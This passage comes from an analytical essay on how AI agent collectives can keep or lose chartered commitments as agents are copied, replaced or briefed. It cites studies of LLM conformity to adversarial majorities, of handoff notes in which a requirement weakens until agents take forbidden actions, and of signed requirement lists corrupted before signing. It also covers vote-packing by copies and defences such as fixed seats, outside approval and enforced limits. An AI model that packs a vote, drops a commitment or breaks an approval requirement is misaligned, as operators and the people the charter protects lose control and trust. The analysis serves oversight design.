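Other studies found that having a majority mattered a great deal. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), one agent made a decision after hearing from five peers. On ambiguous questions about gender, it resisted one or two adversaries but quickly gave in once they were a majority of the five. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) varied how many of an agent's seven peers opposed a wrong answer. When none did, the smallest models conformed to the wrong answer 27.8 per cent of the time. With two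 opposed, the rate was still 25.2 per cent, but with four, a majority of the peers, it fell to 3.5 per cent. Large models conformed only 7.1 per cent of the time when no peer opposed the wrong answer, and almost never when four did.

These findings may differ because one agent's argument can spread to others in a chat, whereas an agent that mainly compares its peers' answers can count them. If so, a collective that deliberates before voting is more vulnerable to a single persuasive newcomer, while one that votes without discussion is more vulnerable to added copies of an agent. The low rates for larger models also suggest that more capable agents might resist both, at least when a question has a right answer they can work out, but the question of whether to keep a charter often has no such answer.

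The 2026 study *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* roughly parallels copying every member equally. It varied group size from 10 to 40 agents while keeping 80 per cent privately opposed to a policy and 20 per cent in favour. Between 55 and 65 per cent conformed at every size, with no clear trend. A stable rate would be expected when the proportions are fixed, but its level is less informative because the opponents had instructions to share their thoughts "while fitting in".

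Agents can also coordinate without a charter or vote, as they did in the attack on the software company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What subagents and successors inherit

What a new agent inherits from the agent that creates it depends on the method. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to a programming tool, distinguishes an ordinary subagent, which starts fresh, from a fork, which inherits the whole conversation so far. A fork of an agent that opposes the charter would probably vote the same way as the original. A fresh subagent has only its instructions and what its model learned in training, so it might support the charter even if an opponent created it.

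In most systems, the brief is the only link between a parent agent and its subagent. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes the interface between an orchestrator and a subagent as fundamentally a prompt, which the subagent interprets in a separate context. Under the rules for agents in *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of delegation, subagents inherit the parent's tools and permissions for the task by default, but the parent has to write each of them a self-contained brief. A parent that forgets to mention a commitment may therefore create a subagent that can break it without knowing it exists.

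*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how commitments weaken in such briefs. In one scenario, a reviewing agent notices that a summary needs security approval before anyone sends it outside the company. The handoff note mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent tries to send the summary without it.

The experiment covered 1,296 episodes with six model configurations, and in every episode the first agent had correctly identified the obstacle. When the next agent received the original statement of the obstacle, it never took the forbidden action. When the note left the matter for someone else to settle later, the requirement lost its force in 76.7 per cent of notes, and the next agent chose the forbidden action 60.8 per cent of the time. Repeated summarising weakened the requirement in 97.2 per cent of notes but led to forbidden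 actions in only 31.9 per cent of cases, so an agent can behave well for a while after the commitment has dropped out of its instructions.

In a further test, Sun and colleagues restored the full description to damaged notes, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2 per cent to zero. Most of the benefit came from the plain stop label, and the details of who could give approval mattered less. The tasks were artificial, and the researchers told the second agent to treat the note as authoritative and not let its caveats stop it, which probably made failures more common than they would be with a more cautious agent.

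*Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) reports that content survives much better. After a strong model passed a message through six successive agents, a grader could still recover at least 97.3 per cent of the answers to factual questions about it. The two studies are compatible, because Sun and colleagues found that a requirement could remain in the text and still lose its force. Their notes also came from situations, such as an existing plan or a deadline, that encouraged the writer to soften the requirement, whereas the relay agents only had to pass the message on.

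One remedy is to pass on the original requirements along with the brief. Chen and colleagues had an orchestrator copy each requirement word for word and express it in a form that a program could check. The program signed the list so that later changes would be visible, and checked the final decision against it. When an adversary interfered, this reduced the share of decisions that broke a requirement from 69.4 to 9.0 per cent with one small model. But the signature protects the list only as it stood when signed. When an adversary corrupted the list before signing, violations rose from 14.6 to 37.5 per cent with that model, and from 16.7 to 97.2 per cent with another. A signature on a charter can likewise show that the text hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that it contains what the founders agreed.

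Long chains of successors can also lose knowledge. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents explored unfamiliar worlds and each left a note for the next. For all six models tested, a chain of eight agents got only about as far as a single continuing agent did in four lives. Most of the loss disappeared when an agent that could read the full record wrote the note. The experiment measured knowledge, not goals, so it does not show whether a successor would keep its predecessor's aims. But it is a reason for a collective to let new members read the charter and past decisions for themselves.

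This evidence therefore leaves open whether a chartered collective's commitments would survive as agents are added or replaced. A direct test would give agents a charter with an amendment rule, let some of them create or replace voters, and follow the group through several generations. It would need to record separately whether the charter's text changed, whether the members still endorsed it and whether they still acted on it. None of the experiments above did this, and none let a society of agents amend its own rules.

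### How a collective differs from a court

Court packing usually has drawbacks for a government, such as lost public support, parliamentary time spent or a conflict with foreign courts. Copying an agent requires little beyond the computing power to run the copy. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a complete copy of the newest version can immediately replace a deleted digital mind. This speed removes much of the protection that delay gives a court. Roosevelt's opponents had more than five months to organise between his announcement and the Senate vote that killed his bill, while Steem's holders lost every elected seat before most of them knew that a contest had begun.

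The new members are also more predictable than judges, who sometimes disappoint the people who chose them, as Stumpf did in Hungary. Bostrom and Shulman observe that copying an AI produces a population with identical motives, provided that its goals do not refer to itself, and that the copies' past behaviour provides plenty of data for predicting what they will do. An agent whose goal was its own survival might compete with its copies. Even copies with shared goals could reach different answers in different contexts, so a packer would still face some uncertainty, but could test a copy before admitting it, which a president cannot do with a judge.

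Shared weaknesses increase the risk that an AI collective will shed its commitments. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experiments on one copy of a digital mind could reveal vulnerabilities that apply to the whole "copy clan". A flaw in a shared model could change every member of a collective at once, even if no one intended it.

Agents also have no tenure. An operator can usually stop an agent, restart it with new instructions or move it to another model at any time. Operators have good reasons to want this power, including to correct agents that malfunction. Giving agents tenure to protect a charter would also protect agents that had turned against it.

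Agent collectives also differ from courts in their legitimacy. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) calls agent collectives a partial analogue of human organisations. They divide work and develop routines, but a committee of agents does not create legitimacy by deliberating. People object to court packing partly because it deprives citizens of a fair hearing from judges they have reason to accept. A company that replaces its own agents wrongs nobody in this way unless it has promised someone that the collective would keep to its charter, or other people depend on the collective doing so.

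The most important difference is that humans normally control who becomes a member. Agents can add voters only if their operators let them create new agents and count those agents as members. A charter meant to bind the agents is therefore fairly safe as long as the operators want to keep it, but one meant to bind the operators is much weaker, because they can replace every member. Such a charter resembles Steemit Inc.'s promise not to vote with its founding coins, which lasted until the company changed hands.

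List's account of responsibility helps identify who has broken a commitment in each case. He holds people responsible for the actions of a group or an AI system if they knowingly carried them out, authorised them or designed the system that took them. An operator who updates nine agents so that they will drop the charter is clearly responsible on this account. If the agents packed the collective themselves, through a power whose danger the designers could not reasonably have foreseen, human responsibility might not cover the whole harm. List thinks such gaps are a reason to consider holding sufficiently capable AI systems responsible. A more immediate remedy is for designers to decide in advance who may admit a voter.

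### Fixed membership

The simplest defence is to fix the number of votes. If the nine-agent collective is limited to nine seats, an opponent's four copies get no votes. The operator could still empty seats, but the charter could keep that from changing the outcome by requiring five votes to change it, a majority of all nine seats, filled or not. If the operator then shut down four supporters, the three opponents would outnumber the two remaining supporters but still be two votes short. The South Africa Act counted absent members in a similar way.

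Swapping agents is harder to prevent. The operator can still give the opponents five votes by changing only two of the six supporters. Fixed membership therefore needs a rule for when a changed agent is still the same member. If an agent keeps its seat through any change of model or instructions, the operator can swap agents freely. If every update vacates the seat, the collective may be unable to repair a security flaw without an election. The rule could instead allow updates that leave the agent's behaviour unchanged in a set of cases chosen in advance. This would catch obvious swaps, though the agent might still behave differently in other cases.

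Fixing the number of agents also prevents the collective from growing when it has more work, which is part of the reason for using agents. To address this, the collective could separate workers from voters, creating as many subagents as its tasks require while leaving decisions about the charter to the nine seats. Subagents could still influence the voters through the information they report, but they could not outvote them.

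### Outside approval of new agents

Another defence is to require a majority of existing members to approve each new voter, as in the stricter version of joint consensus. The six supporters could then refuse the four copies. But a majority that had already captured the body could also use this rule to keep its opponents out.

Approval for a new agent can also come from outside the collective. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed security protocol, an agent that wants to create another must request a credential from a central component, which checks the parent's own credentials and limits how many generations of agents may follow. The new agent cannot receive any power that its parent lacks, and its credential expires no later than the parent's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) found several proposals that narrow an agent's authority at each step, but called this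 a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

Requiring that a child agent have no more authority than its parent does not by itself prevent packing. An opponent with one vote could create four copies with one vote each, and together they would cast five votes without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the system has to make the parent split its vote with its copies, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest for human duplicates, rather than let it give each copy a full vote.

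Approval rules also need an accurate list of members. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that subagents may keep running after the agent that launched them has stopped, and recommends that a signal to stop reach them as well. The equivalent for a voting body is a public register of who has a vote, who admitted them and when. Users could then ask, as the European Court of Human Rights did about the Polish panel, whether the body that decided was "established by law". The register would have to cover updates as well as new agents, because an update can change how an agent votes without changing the list.

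Bostrom and Shulman mention a safeguard suited to updates, in which operators keep an earlier saved version of a digital mind and let it approve or veto later changes after observing their effects. In the example, the nine earlier versions would presumably vote 6 to 3 to reject an update that turned all nine against the charter. It would also slow down good changes. An earlier version may lack the knowledge that made a change necessary, and it would tend to preserve any mistakes it already had.

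### Keeping commitments outside the vote

A collective can also protect a commitment by limiting what its members are able to do, so that the commitment doesn't depend on their votes. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes six limits for each session of work, including how many times agents may delegate, how many irreversible effects they may cause and how much they may spend on computing. The limits are set when the session starts, the surrounding software enforces them, and the agents cannot negotiate them. If software enforced a charter's ban on payments above a certain sum in this way, the collective could not make such a payment even if its members voted for it unanimously.

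Sun and colleagues' results give some support to this approach. When they left the damaged notes unrepaired but checked permissions before the agent acted, forbidden actions fell from 85.2 per cent to zero, even though the collective understood its commitment no better than before. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* likewise recommends checking authority at every privileged action, not only at the start of a task.

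The approach works best for commitments that a program can check, such as spending limits, access to files or a required signature. A promise to treat applicants fairly is harder to turn into a permission, and somebody still has to interpret it. Chen and colleagues tested a stricter check that blocked every decision corrupted before signing, but it also refused between 11.1 and 45.8 per cent of harmless requests, depending on the model. They consider this a best case because they designed the check with the same fixed attacks in mind.

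Permissions also leave decisions about admission to the people who administer them. If the company that runs the agents also controls the permissions, it can drop the charter by changing a setting. This may be acceptable when the charter exists to keep the agents under the company's control, but if it protects customers or the public from the company, someone else has to control the permissions.

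That third party might be a regulator, a group of customers or another AI system. Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that two mutually distrustful parties build or inspect together and then rely on to enforce an agreement. They add that this fails if one side can hide a flaw from the other. A treaty bot that many parties relied on would also need protection against replacement, since whoever could update it could change every agreement it enforced. Requiring all the parties to approve each update would give that protection, although any one could then block a repair.
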